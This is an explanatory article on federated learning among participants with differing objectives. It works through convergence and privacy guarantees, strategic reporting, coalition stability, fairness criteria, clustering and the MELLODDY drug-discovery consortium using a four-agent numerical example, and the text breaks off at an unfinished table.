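# Federated learning among agents with different goals: which convergence and privacy guarantees still hold

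## Federated learning, its two guarantees, and what different goals change

Federated learning lets several parties train a machine learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each party, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains on its own records and sends out only a list of numbers, which a central server uses to adjust a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without uploading any of it. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 Google was using the method for next-word prediction on its phone keyboard, Apple for the classifier behind "Hey Siri", and the MELLODDY consortium for drug discovery.

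An *agent* is any participant that trains locally and shares something with the others; most papers say client or worker. The *server* collects what the agents send, combines it and sends back the result. An agent's *update* is what it sends in one round. In some federations the agents are millions of phones, each of which may take part only once. In others they are organisations, perhaps only two, which take part in most rounds.

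People who join a federation usually rely on two guarantees. The convergence guarantee is that training settles on the best model by a stated measure. The privacy guarantee is that what leaves an agent's machine discloses little about its data. Both rest on theorems, and some of the theorems' premises appear only in the surrounding prose. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, writes that the organisations in a federation "share a common objective" and that regulation or business constraints keep them from pooling their data. His example is a group of competing hospitals.

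### What the agents minimise

Write x for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Agent i has a *local objective* F_i(x), a function that gives its loss when the model has parameters x; lower is better. Standard federated learning minimises the *average objective*, the mean of the local ones over all N agents:

F(x) = (1/N) · Σ F_i(x)

McMahan and colleagues weight each agent in proportion to its number of records, whereas a plain mean weights all agents equally.

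*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which four agents share a model with a single parameter x.

| Agent | Local objective | Own optimum | Lowest possible loss | Loss at x = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x² | 0 | 0 | 1.5625 |
| B | (x−1)² + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0625 |
| C | 3(x−2)² + 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.6875 |
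| D | (x−0.5)² + 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5625 |

The average of the four functions is F(x) = 1.5x² − 3.75x + 4.8125, which is lowest at x = 1.25. No agent has its own optimum there. The minimum lies to the right of the mean of the four optima, 0.875, because agent C's loss, which is lowest at x = 2, rises three times as steeply as the others'.

### One round of training

The *gradient* of F_i, written ∇F_i(x), is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an agent lowers its loss by moving the parameters a little the opposite way. The simplest federated procedure, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, uses one gradient per agent per round:

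1. The server sends the current model x to the agents.
2. Each agent computes the gradient ∇F_i(x) on its own data, or estimates it from a random sample of that data.
3. Each agent sends its gradient to the server.
4. The server averages the gradients and takes a step of size η (the learning rate): x ← x − η · (1/N) · Σ ∇F_i(x).

The average of the agents' gradients is the gradient of the average objective F. So when every agent participates and computes exact gradients, FedSGD is ordinary gradient descent on F, with the computation spread over several machines.

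The four agents start at x = 0 with η = 0.1. Their gradients are 0, −2, −12 and −1, which average −3.75, so the server moves the model to 0.375. The next round moves it to 0.6375. Each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to 1.25.

FedSGD needs many rounds, and on phones communication is a much bigger bottleneck than computation. *Federated averaging*, or FedAvg, has each agent take several gradient steps on its own copy of the model, then send the server either the changed model or its difference from the one it received. The server averages these. With a single local step, FedAvg is identical to FedSGD, because averaging models that have each moved one step from the same starting model is the same as moving that model by the average step. McMahan and colleagues found that more local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with FedSGD.

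With two local steps, the procedures give different results. From x = 0, agent A stays at 0, B reaches 0.36, C reaches 1.68 and D reaches 0.18, for an average of 0.555. Between rounds, each agent moves toward its own optimum. This effect, called *drift*, can change where training ends up and how fast it gets there.

Averaging trained models is riskier than averaging gradients. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The averaged network was much worse than either original when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than both when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, so every agent begins each round from the model that the server has just sent.

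*Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente, Soares and Jakovetić, 2025) describes a round in the same three steps of broadcast, local training and upload, but with the broadcast typically going to only some of the agents, called the *cohort* for that round. In the example, all four agents take part in every round.

### What a convergence theorem assumes

Two properties of the loss do most of the work in these theorems. A function F is *L-smooth* if its gradient cannot change abruptly:

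‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y

The double bars denote length. A small L means a gently bending surface, on which a step of moderate size is safe. A function is *μ-strongly convex* if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a bowl of curvature μ:

F(y) ≥ F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2) · ‖y − x‖² for all x and y

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A strongly convex function has exactly one minimum and no flat regions where training could stall. In the example, Agent C's function has curvature 6 and the other three agents' functions have curvature 2, so the average objective has L = μ = 3.

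The proof for FedSGD takes three lines. Let F* be the lowest value of F, and let the step size be 1/L. Smoothness guarantees that one step from x to x⁺ lowers the loss by a definite amount:

F(x⁺) ≤ F(x) − (1/(2L)) · ‖∇F(x)‖²

Strong convexity guarantees that the gradient is large wherever the loss is still high:

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ · (F(x) − F*)

Put the second inequality into the first, and the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor every round:

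F(x⁺) − F* ≤ (1 − μ/L) · (F(x) − F*)

If L is ten times μ, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error. Neural networks are not convex, so the usual theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient of F is close to zero, which may not be the best model.

Many theorems about local steps or about malicious agents need a further premise, a limit on how far the agents' gradients spread around their mean. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use the version called *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*:

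(1/N) · Σ ‖∇F_i(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇F(x)‖² for all x

They sum over the honest agents only. G² is the spread allowed where the average gradient is zero, and B² is the rate at which the spread may grow as the average gradient grows. Older work on malicious agents often set B = 0, which puts the same cap on the spread for every possible model. Allouah and colleagues show that this cap fails even when two agents with one record each fit a straight line. One agent's gradient equals the parameter and the other's is always zero, so the spread between them has no upper limit.

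The four agents fail it too. At x = 1.25 their gradients are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. These sum to zero, but their average square is 7.25, so G² must be at least 7.25. Far from this point the spread grows without limit, because C's gradient changes three times as fast as the others'. The inequality still holds everywhere with B² = 1 and G² = 10.625.

### What a privacy theorem promises

Keeping data local gives only limited privacy, because the updates that participants share can reveal the data. McMahan and colleagues pointed out early on that if a model takes as input which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Malinovskii's survey of the field treats it as established that an attacker can reconstruct sensitive records from shared updates. Formal privacy guarantees therefore come from techniques that designers add to federated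 learning, chiefly differential privacy and secure aggregation.

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one contribution can change what the procedure releases. Let M be the randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

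With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the bound. The usual way to meet the definition is to cap the size of each contribution and add random noise in proportion to the cap. D and D′ can also differ in one agent's whole dataset, which protects the agent and not just a single record, but usually requires more noise.

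*Secure aggregation* hides the individual updates from the server, which learns only their sum. In a common construction, each pair of agents agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. At x = 0, the four agents would then send scrambled numbers in place of 0, −2, −12 and −1. The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server obtains −15, divides by four and takes the same step as before. Working protocols also have to handle agents that drop out halfway. Secure aggregation does not limit what the sum itself may reveal.

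Secure aggregation controls who sees a single update, while differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from any output, including the finished model. The basic proofs for secure aggregation assume participants are *honest-but-curious*, meaning they follow every prescribed step but try to learn what they can from the messages they see.

### Four situations behind the same updates

Papers on federated learning use "heterogeneity" for several things, and the differences matter to someone deciding whether to join. Under *data heterogeneity*, the agents share a loss function but hold data from different distributions. Under *goal divergence*, the losses themselves differ, so the agents would disagree about the best model even if they all had the same data. A *strategic agent* departs from the protocol when doing so serves its own objective. A *malicious agent*, called Byzantine in the literature,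 may send anything, whether because of sabotage or a software bug.

Papers on federated learning do not always distinguish agents with different goals from agents with different data. *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues, 2021) uses "objective heterogeneity" for what happens when the agents' datasets differ. Wang and colleagues give each agent its own loss f_i but remark that these are "often the same", so their formulas allow the losses to differ, while their discussion is mostly about agents that share one.

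In the example, the updates give little evidence of which situation holds. For data heterogeneity, the first situation, suppose each agent has four records, each with an input a and a target b. The model predicts a·x, and all four agents use the squared error (ax − b)². All of A's records have input 1 and target 0. B's inputs are all 1, and its targets are 0, 0, 2 and 2. C has inputs 1, 1, 1 and 3 with targets 4, 0, 2 and 6. D's inputs are all 1, and its targets are 3.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Averaging the squared errors within each agent yields exactly the four functions in the table. Fitting one line to all sixteen records gives x = 1.25. If the agents want the line that best fits everyone's records, 1.25 is the right answer, and A preferred 0 because it had seen only four records.

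Suppose that x is the strictness of a spam filter on a mail system that the four share, and that all of them have read the same mail. A wants the filter off. C wants it at 2 and minds a deviation three times as much as anybody else. The functions are again those in the table, so every update and intermediate model is the same as before, and training still ends at 1.25. But more mail will not bring A's and C's preferences closer.

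Agent C's update, 6(x−2), also has two less benign explanations. C's true loss might be (x−2)² + 2, with gradient 2(x−2), which C triples to pull the model toward its own optimum, x = 2. Or C might have no stake in the model and send 6(x−2) only to push it upwards.

| Situation | Why C sends 6(x−2) | Where training ends | Minimum of the true average objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different data | One of its records has a larger input | 1.25 | 1.25 |
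| Different goals | It cares more, and wants 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Strategic reporting | It triples its true gradient | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Malicious behaviour | It wants to push the model up | 1.25 | 0.5, counting only A, B and D |

The last entry uses the target that Allouah and colleagues set for federations with malicious members, which is the average loss of the honest members. Anyone watching the server would see the same numbers in all four rows, even though the agent with the unusual update is reporting truthfully in the first two.

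The three-line proof above used only the smoothness and curvature of F, so it would also hold for functions that four people had made up without any records. *First Analysis of Local GD on Heterogeneous Data* (Khaled, Mishchenko and Richtárik, 2019) likewise places its assumptions on the functions, which must be smooth and convex, and lets the data behind them differ arbitrarily. The strongest example is FedLin, the algorithm of Mitra and colleagues. For smooth and strongly convex losses and exact gradients, they prove that it converges to the minimum of the average objective, with the error shrinking by a constant factor each round, without assuming any similarity between the agents' functions. They wrote with differing datasets in mind, but the theorem also covers the spam filter.

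A convergence theorem proved for agents with different data also holds for agents with different goals, provided that the functions meet its conditions. But it guarantees only that the procedure finds the minimum of F.

Some cases also involve differences in both data and goals. One is *concept shift*. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) uses the term for agents who attach different labels to the same input, and gives personal preference as one cause. Two people who disagree about whether the same message is spam have differently labeled data because they want different things. Chakarov and colleagues study another case, in which agents share one loss function but each cares only about the model's accuracy on its own distribution. That alone gives an agent a reason to misreport. Agents can therefore share a loss function and still have different goals. A more useful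 test is whether they would still disagree about the best model after seeing all the data.

### The premises outside the algebra

When agents have different goals, the inequalities still hold, but the assumptions behind them are harder to justify. Anyone who sets up or evaluates a federation needs answers to five questions.

- **Is the average what anyone wants?** At x = 1.25 agent B is within 0.0625 of its lowest possible loss, while C is 1.6875 above its own. C's factor of three also gives it more pull on the result, and the four may never have agreed that a unit of one agent's loss should count the same as a unit of another's.
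- **Is the dissimilarity bounded, and by how much?** Agents who sample from the same population produce similar gradients once they have enough records. Agents with different losses have no such reason to draw closer, so the constants G and B have to come from somewhere else.
- **Are the updates honest?** In the proofs for FedSGD, the server receives the true gradient of F_i or an unbiased estimate of it. In those for FedAvg, it receives the change of model that an agent's local steps along such gradients have really produced. An agent that dislikes where the average lies can gain by sending something else.
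- **How many agents are malicious?** Theorems about robustness take a maximum number as given, and the server does not know who the malicious agents are. An honest agent with unusual goals may look like one of them.
- **Do those who must protect privacy follow the protocol?** Somebody has to cap the contributions, add the noise and keep the masks secret. Depending on the design this is the server or the agents themselves, and either may have an interest in the outcome of the training or in what the others are trying to achieve.

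## Choosing what to optimise and how much to share

An agent can join a federation or train alone on its own records. Pooling reduces the random error from having few records, but it pulls the model toward the other agents' data or goals. Whether to join depends on which effect is larger. Agents that join must then decide what the shared model should minimise and how much of each agent's model to share.

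### When joining pays

The trade-off has an exact form when the model is a single number. Suppose agent i wants to estimate its own true mean θ_i and has m records, each equal to θ_i plus random noise of variance σ². If it trains alone, it averages its records, and its expected squared error is

σ²/m

Now suppose that n agents, each with m records, average their estimates. The result centres on θ̄, the mean of the n true means. Its variance is only σ²/(nm), because it draws on n times as many records. Agent i's expected squared error is the squared gap between its own mean and the average mean, plus that variance:

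(θ_i − θ̄)² + σ²/(nm)

So joining pays for agent i if

(θ_i − θ̄)² < (σ²/m) · (1 − 1/n)

With σ² = 4, m = 10 and n = 4, an agent alone has an error of 0.4, and joining reduces that error only if the gap is below about 0.55. Adding agents barely raises this limit, which stays below 0.64 however many join. Adding records lowers it, to about 0.055 with 1,000 records each. An agent whose goals differ from the others' will therefore do better alone once it has enough records.

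The optima of agents A to D from the four-agent example can serve as true means.

| Agent | True mean | Error alone | Error with all four | Error if only A, B and D join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| C | 2 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 0.40 (alone) |
| D | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

B and D benefit from a federation of all four agents, but A and C would do better alone. If C leaves, A gains slightly by staying. B would then prefer to pair only with D, for an error of 0.26, but D would refuse because it gains from having A on its other side.

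In practice the agents do not know their true means. Agent i can only compare its own estimate with the average estimate, and the noise in that comparison has a standard deviation of √((σ²/m)(1 − 1/n)), which equals the limit in the test. If the noise is normal, an agent with no true gap would still observe one larger than 0.55 about a third of the time.

### Which groups hold together

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, work out what agents should do when they know only how much agents differ in general. Each agent knows the number of records, the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the true means across agents, but not whether its own mean is unusual. With m records each, an agent's expected error in a group of n is

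σ²/(nm) + τ² · (n − 1)/n

This is lower than σ²/m exactly when m < σ²/τ². The condition does not depend on the size of the group, so either everyone should merge or everyone should train alone. The four means in the table have a variance of about 0.73, so the threshold is 5.5 records. With ten records each, all the agents would train alone, and A, B and D would miss the gain from merging because they do not know that they are similar.

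Choosing a group is a *hedonic game*, in which each player cares only about who else is in its group. An arrangement is *core-stable* if no set of agents could form a new group that all of them prefer. It is *individually stable* if no agent can move to a group it prefers without making any agent already there worse off. In the table, the arrangement with A, B and D together and C alone is core-stable.

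When agents have unequal amounts of data, they may prefer different partners. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, which makes the threshold ten records. Agents a and b have 5 records each, and c has 25. Alone, their errors are 2, 2 and 0.4. Agent c would do best pairing with just one of the small agents, which would cut its error to 0.39. But that small agent's error would be 1.72, compared with 1.5 if it paired with the other small agent. The only stable arrangement has a and b together and c alone. They prove that when agents come in two sizes, an individually stable arrangement always exists, and they give an efficient way to find it, but it may not be core-stable.

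A regulator or a consortium's sponsor may care more about the total error than about each agent's. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) shows how to minimise the total, weighting each agent's error by its number of records. The method starts with every agent alone, adds agents to one group from the smallest upwards, and stops at the first agent whose error would rise if it joined. In the example with three agents, this gives the stable arrangement again. The two usual choices, one federation for everybody or none at all, can each have a total error that exceeds the lowest possible by an arbitrarily large factor. A stable arrangement has a total error at most nine times the lowest possible.

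These results cover mean estimation and, with enough records, linear regression. No comparable formula gives the threshold for a neural network, so an agent has to train both ways and compare the results on held-out data.

### What the shared model should minimise

The average objective gives the lowest total loss and puts the four agents' model at 1.25. But under this rule, any increase in one agent's loss is acceptable if the others' combined loss falls by more. If the server weights agents by their number of records, an agent with few records may end up with a model fitted mostly to an agent with many.

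An alternative is to minimise the loss of the worst-off agent. Mohri and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as *agnostic federated learning*. The largest of the agents' losses equals the largest weighted average of them, over all non-negative weights λ_i that sum to one, so the problem becomes

min over x, max over λ of Σ λ_i · F_i(x)

The server repeatedly shifts weight toward the agents with the highest losses, then updates the model using the agents' gradients, averaged with the new weights. The resulting model also has the lowest worst-case loss when the proportions of the agents' data in use are unknown. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, object that the method works only in networks of a few dozen agents, because it treats each agent as a separate domain.

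In the four-agent example, it makes sense to compare *excess losses*, meaning each agent's loss minus the lowest it could have. The largest excess loss is minimised at x = 1.27, where A and C both have an excess of 1.61. At the average solution, x = 1.25, A's excess is 1.56 and C's is 1.69. The two solutions are close because C's steeper loss already gives it more influence on the average.

A weaker aim is to find a *Pareto-optimal* model, meaning that no other model is better for one agent and at least as good for all the rest. In the example, every x from 0 to 2 qualifies, since moving right raises A's loss and moving left raises C's. For neural networks, theorems guarantee only a *Pareto-stationary* point, where no direction d satisfies ∇F_i(x) · d < 0 for every agent i. Equivalently, some weighted average of the agents' gradients is zero.

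*Federated Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) gives a procedure for agents that may each care about several objectives and share some of them with others:

1. Each agent runs several local steps separately for each objective it cares about, and sends one update per objective.
2. The server averages the updates for each objective over the agents that hold it.
3. The server finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the weighted average of these updates as short as possible.
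4. The server moves the model along that weighted average.

With exact gradients and one local step, a small enough move of this kind lowers every objective, unless the weighted average is zero, in which case the model is already Pareto-stationary. After T rounds, the error is of order e^(−μT) for strongly convex objectives and 1/T for non-convex ones. With gradients estimated from random samples, the rates are about 1/T and 1/√T respectively, the same as for a single objective.

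In the four-agent example, runs from three different starting points all satisfy the theorem, but the starting point alone determines which agent the result favours. At x = 0, A's gradient is zero, so the server puts all the weight on A and the model never moves, which leaves C with an excess loss of 12. From x = 3, where a smaller x would reduce all four agents' losses, the model moves down to C's optimum at x = 2 and stops. From x = 1, it doesn't move.

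FedFV, the algorithm of Wang, Fan and colleagues, keeps the averaging but first removes conflicts between gradients. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, so that a step that helps one agent hurts the other. In that case the server removes from g_i the part that works against g_j:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) · g_j

The server processes the agents' gradients from lowest to highest training loss, because the final average conflicts least with the gradients processed last. It can leave the gradients of some high-loss agents unaltered, and if it leaves every agent's gradient unaltered, the method is FedAvg. The server then averages the corrected gradients. It also stores recent gradients from agents absent from the current round, and removes any part of the new average that conflicts with them. Finally, it scales the result to the length of the uncorrected average.

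For two kinds of agents with smooth, convex losses, FedFV provably reaches either a Pareto-stationary point or the minimum of the average objective. For more than two, the proof also requires the corrected average gradient to stay within 60 degrees of the true average gradient and have no greater length. Whether this holds depends on the training run, so nobody can check it beforehand from the agents' objectives.

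With a single parameter, the correction reduces opposing gradients to zero. If the four agents start at x = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, all non-zero gradients point the same way and the model moves to 0.375. There, A's update would move the model left and the others' would move it right, so every corrected gradient is zero and training stops. This is an extreme case, because with many parameters the correction removes only part of each gradient. The result still satisfies the theorem, because 0.375 is Pareto-optimal.

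Pareto stationarity is therefore useful for ruling out models that could still be improved for every agent. Choosing among the remaining models requires deciding how much weight to give each agent's loss, as it does with Pareto methods for language models.

### Losses need a common scale

That decision is hard to make if the agents' losses are in different units. One hospital might report the squared error of a predicted length of stay, and another the rate of missed diagnoses. Even when agents use the same formula, one agent's data may be noisier, so its loss stays high under any model.

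Two changes to the four-agent example show how much this matters. The first raises agent D's lowest possible loss from 3 to 6, as if its data contained more noise that no model could predict. The second divides agent C's loss by three, which only changes the units. Neither change affects how any agent ranks the possible models.

| Rule | Original losses | D's lowest loss raised to 6 | C's loss divided by 3 |
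|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Lowest worst loss | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Lowest worst excess loss | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Pareto-optimal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

C's units affect which model minimises the average loss, but D's noise does not, because it only adds a constant to D's loss, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Both affect the raw worst-case rule, so it can optimise the model for whichever agent has the least predictable data. Subtracting each agent's lowest possible loss removes the effect of noise but not of units. Only the Pareto-optimal set is the same in every column. It involves no comparison between agents, so it also cannot determine which agent to favour.

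Agents that want a shared model therefore need to agree on a unit for comparing their results before training starts. They could use money if all of them can price their errors. They could also use the percentage by which the shared model improves on what each agent could achieve alone. This percentage at least shows which agents have a reason to leave. Both measures depend on figures the agents report themselves.

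### Splitting the federation

If no single model suits everybody, the server can train several. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, state explicitly what ordinary federated learning takes for granted. There is supposed to be one parameter setting θ* that is at least as good as all nearby settings for every agent at the same time:

R_i(θ*) ≤ R_i(θ) for all θ near θ* and all agents i

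R_i is agent i's expected loss on its own distribution. The assumption fails if the model is too simple to fit every agent, or if agents give the same input different labels. The paper's example is a classifier for attractive faces when half the users like glasses and half do not. The assumption also fails for the four agents, since no two of them share a best value of x.

The server tests whether to split the agents after ordinary training has finished. It splits them if the average gradient is close to zero while at least one agent's gradient is still large. Both conditions hold only if the agents' gradients point in different directions. If every agent's gradient is small, one model suits everyone, and splitting would only deprive agents of each other's data.

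The server computes the cosine similarity between each pair of agents' updates. It then divides the agents into two groups so that the highest similarity between members of different groups is as low as possible. If the data come from two distributions and each agent has enough records, the similarity is 1 within a group and −1 across groups. The server retrains each group and compares the updates again.

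At x = 1.25, the four agents' gradients average to zero, but the individual gradients are not small. Only C's is negative, so the server separates C from the rest. C's model then moves to 2, and A, B and D retrain theirs to 0.5. The average excess loss falls from 0.97 to 0.125, but B's excess loss rises from 0.06 to 0.25 because C had been keeping the shared model close to B's optimum.

Sattler and colleagues claim that clustering can never do worse than ordinary federated learning, since the server keeps the original model and can return to it. For B, that is true only if each agent is allowed to return to it individually. The server also has to decide whether to stop or separate the agents. At 0.5, A and B still have gradients of 1 and −1, so whether they stay together depends on how large a gradient the operator tolerates.

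One shared model can be a better starting point than several clustered ones, even when users have conflicting preferences. Kim (2026) found this in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* when training reward models, which predict what a user prefers, provided that users could fine-tune long enough on their own data.

### Shared layers and private outputs

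A neural network can also share some of its layers and keep others private. The early layers, or *trunk*, turn an input into a list of features, and the last layers, or *head*, turn the features into a prediction. Write u for the parameters of the trunk and v_i for those of agent i's head. The agents then minimise

(1/N) · Σ F_i(u, v_i)

In each round, an agent computes gradients for the shared trunk and its own head, sends only the trunk's gradient to the server, and updates the head locally. The agents need to agree on which features are worth computing, but no longer on what the model should predict. They can still disagree about the features if the trunk is too small to represent all the ones they need.

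MELLODDY, the drug-discovery consortium, used this design with ten competing pharmaceutical companies. Each company had decades of laboratory tests, or *assays*, of how chemical compounds behave, such as whether a compound blocks a certain protein. The model predicts the results from a compound's structure. According to *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022), each partner built models for its own private assays on top of a representation they all shared. The federation had more than 100,000 prediction tasks.

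The companies could not compare their data even to prepare for training. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even knowing which of one company's compounds resemble another's is commercially sensitive. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2023) describes how the platform cryptographically combined the partners' gradients after every training iteration.

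The primary results come from a preprint, *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx and colleagues, 2022), which used over 2.6 billion measurements on more than 21 million compounds from over 40,000 assays. Each of the ten companies improved the aggregate performance of its classification models, its regression models or both. Gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

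The improvements were modest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a later review, puts them at 4% and 2% in relative improvement of proximity to perfection. The name suggests this is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the federated model closes. If so, a company whose classification score was 0.70 would have reached about 0.71. The review also reports a median rise of 12% in conformal efficiency, which measures how often a model can give a single answer at a fixed error rate.

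MELLODDY is good evidence that commercial rivals can gain from a common trunk, but weaker evidence about agents whose goals conflict. The companies wanted to predict different things, but none wanted the trunk to perform badly on a rival's task so that it would perform well on their own. The gains are averages over each company's assays, so predictions for individual assays may have become worse.

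Other companies have since tried similar arrangements. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly lets other companies use its models in return for training the models on their data. It also describes FAITE, a five-company pilot for biologic drugs such as antibodies. Data on these drugs are harder to combine because laboratories use different assays and formats.

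### Mixing a local model with a shared one

An agent can also train both a local and a shared model and take a weighted average of the two. For the mean estimates from the start of the section, let w be the weight on the local estimate. With σ² = 4, m = 10 and n = 4, the expected squared error of an agent with gap g is

0.1 + 0.3 · w² + (1 − w)² · g²

This is lowest at w = g²/(g² + 0.3). An agent at the limit of 0.55 has an error of 0.4 either alone or in the federation, but an equal mixture of the two estimates reduces it to 0.25. Even agent C, whose error triples if it uses only the shared estimate, can reduce its error from 0.40 to 0.34 by giving that estimate a weight of about 19%.

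Donahue and Kleinberg prove that, in their setting, every agent benefits from putting some weight on the shared model, so no agent wants to leave the full federation on its own. A group of agents might still want to leave together. In one example, three agents have 30 records each and a fourth has 300. With the best weights, the small agents' error is 0.280 in the full federation and 0.278 if they exclude the large agent, which otherwise dominates the shared model.

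That incentive disappears if every agent can choose a separate weight for each of the others' models, because an agent gains nothing by excluding a member it can give a weight of zero. The small agents' error in the full federation then falls to 0.269. However, agents, or a server acting for them, need access to each individual model and not just to the average. Policies in reinforcement learning can be mixed in a similar way.

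All these weights depend on quantities that agents can only estimate. In practice, an agent sets aside part of its data for validation and picks the weight that performs best on it.

### Agents that make different decisions

In some federations, participants use the model's predictions to make decisions. A utility, for example, predicts electricity prices to decide when to buy. Two utilities may want the same forecast but suffer differently from its errors because they pay different prices or face different limits on what they can do. Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel (2026) analyse this case in *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints*.

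Each agent predicts a vector of costs ĉ and then picks the decision w in its feasible set S with the lowest predicted cost. Its *regret* is the extra cost of w over the best decision in S, with both measured under the true costs c. The agents train on SPO+, a substitute for regret that is easier to optimise. They can differ in c, S or both.

A small difference between agents' objectives can lead to very different optimal decisions. Suppose each of two agents must buy at least one unit in total from two suppliers, and at most one unit from each. The first agent pays 1 and 1 + ε per unit, and the second pays 1 + ε and 1. However small ε > 0 is, the first agent buys only from the first supplier and the second agent buys only from the second supplier, so their decisions stay at different corners of the feasible set. If the feasible set were a disc, the two decisions would converge as ε shrinks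 to zero.

The bounds reflect this. For the same prediction ĉ, the losses of two agents differ by at most

2‖ĉ‖ · (δ + D) + T

δ measures how much the feasible sets differ in shape, and D is the diameter of the smaller set. T depends on the differences in costs and shape, and is zero when the agents are identical. D remains even then, and Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel show by example that no general bound can omit it. If the feasible sets are strongly convex, meaning that they curve everywhere, a term that shrinks with the differences replaces D.

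This leads to a new version of the test for joining. Let Δ_j be the largest difference, over all models under consideration, between agent j's expected loss and the federation's average. Let ε_j and ε_mix be bounds on the error from having limited data, alone and pooled. The guarantee for the shared model is better than the one for the local model if

Δ_j < ε_j − ε_mix

As in estimating a mean, the condition holds when the benefit of more data exceeds the harm from differences between agents. But it compares two worst-case guarantees, so an agent that fails it may still gain. It also assumes that training finds the best model for the pooled data.

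The experiments used 20 simulated agents and two problems. In the first, agents filled a knapsack under a budget, which gives a feasible set with corners. The shared model had a higher average regret than local models, at 1.37% against 1.21%, but a lower median, at 0.65% against 1.10%, so the typical agent gained while a minority lost heavily. In the second problem, agents chose investment portfolios from a curved feasible set, and the shared model had the lower average regret, at 9.84% against 11.54%. A mixture of the shared and local models, with weights that each agent chose on validation data, had the lowest average regret in both problems, at 0.77% and 7.84%. Agents with little data put more weight on the shared model.

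They also ran a case study with real 2025 electricity prices from 19 zones of PJM, which manages the grid across 13 US states. An agent in each zone used the weather forecast to pick the cheapest hours of the day to buy power. The authors chose the amounts to buy arbitrarily.

| Change in regret compared with local models | Shared model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average over zones | −8.2% | −10.0% |
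| Worst-off zone | +21.2% | +5.8% |
| Average harm in the worst-off fifth | +8.8% | +2.4% |

Anyone looking only at the average would have recommended the shared model to all 19 zones. The mixture protects the outliers much better, but a zone can still choose the wrong weight. Five zones put almost no weight on the shared model, although it would have done better than the local model in four of them, if only marginally in one. In the PEPCO zone, it would have reduced regret from 67.0 to 59.3. Each zone had six months of training data. If a fifth of that was held back for validation, as in the simulations, each zone chose its weight using about 36 days of data.

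## Checking whether training converges, and to what point

If a federation has agreed to minimise the average objective F, FedSGD finds the minimum because every round is a gradient step on F. In FedAvg, the agents take several steps on their own objectives between rounds, so the shared model may converge to a different point. The training curve flattens out in both cases, so the operator cannot tell from it whether the model has reached the minimum of F.

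### Where FedAvg stops

For quadratic losses, the stopping point has an exact formula. Suppose agent i's loss is (c_i/2) · (x − x_i*)² plus a constant, where c_i is its curvature and x_i* its own optimum. Each gradient step of size η multiplies the agent's distance from x_i* by 1 − ηc_i. After H local steps from the shared model x, the agent has therefore moved by

w_i · (x_i* − x), where w_i = 1 − (1 − ηc_i)^H

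So w_i is the fraction of the way to its own optimum that agent i covers in one round. The server averages these moves, and the shared model stops changing when they cancel out. Setting their sum to zero gives

x∞ = Σ w_i · x_i* / Σ w_i

Patel's (2025) doctoral thesis, *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, derives the same formula for models with many parameters, with matrices in place of the curvatures. The minimum of F is also a weighted average of the agents' optima, but its weights are the curvatures c_i. The two points coincide when H = 1, because then w_i = ηc_i.

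In the four-agent example, A, B and D have curvature 2 and C has curvature 6. With η = 0.1 and a start at x = 0, the formula gives these results:

| Local steps per round | Weight of A, B and D | Weight of C | Where training stops | Rounds to come within 0.01 of that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
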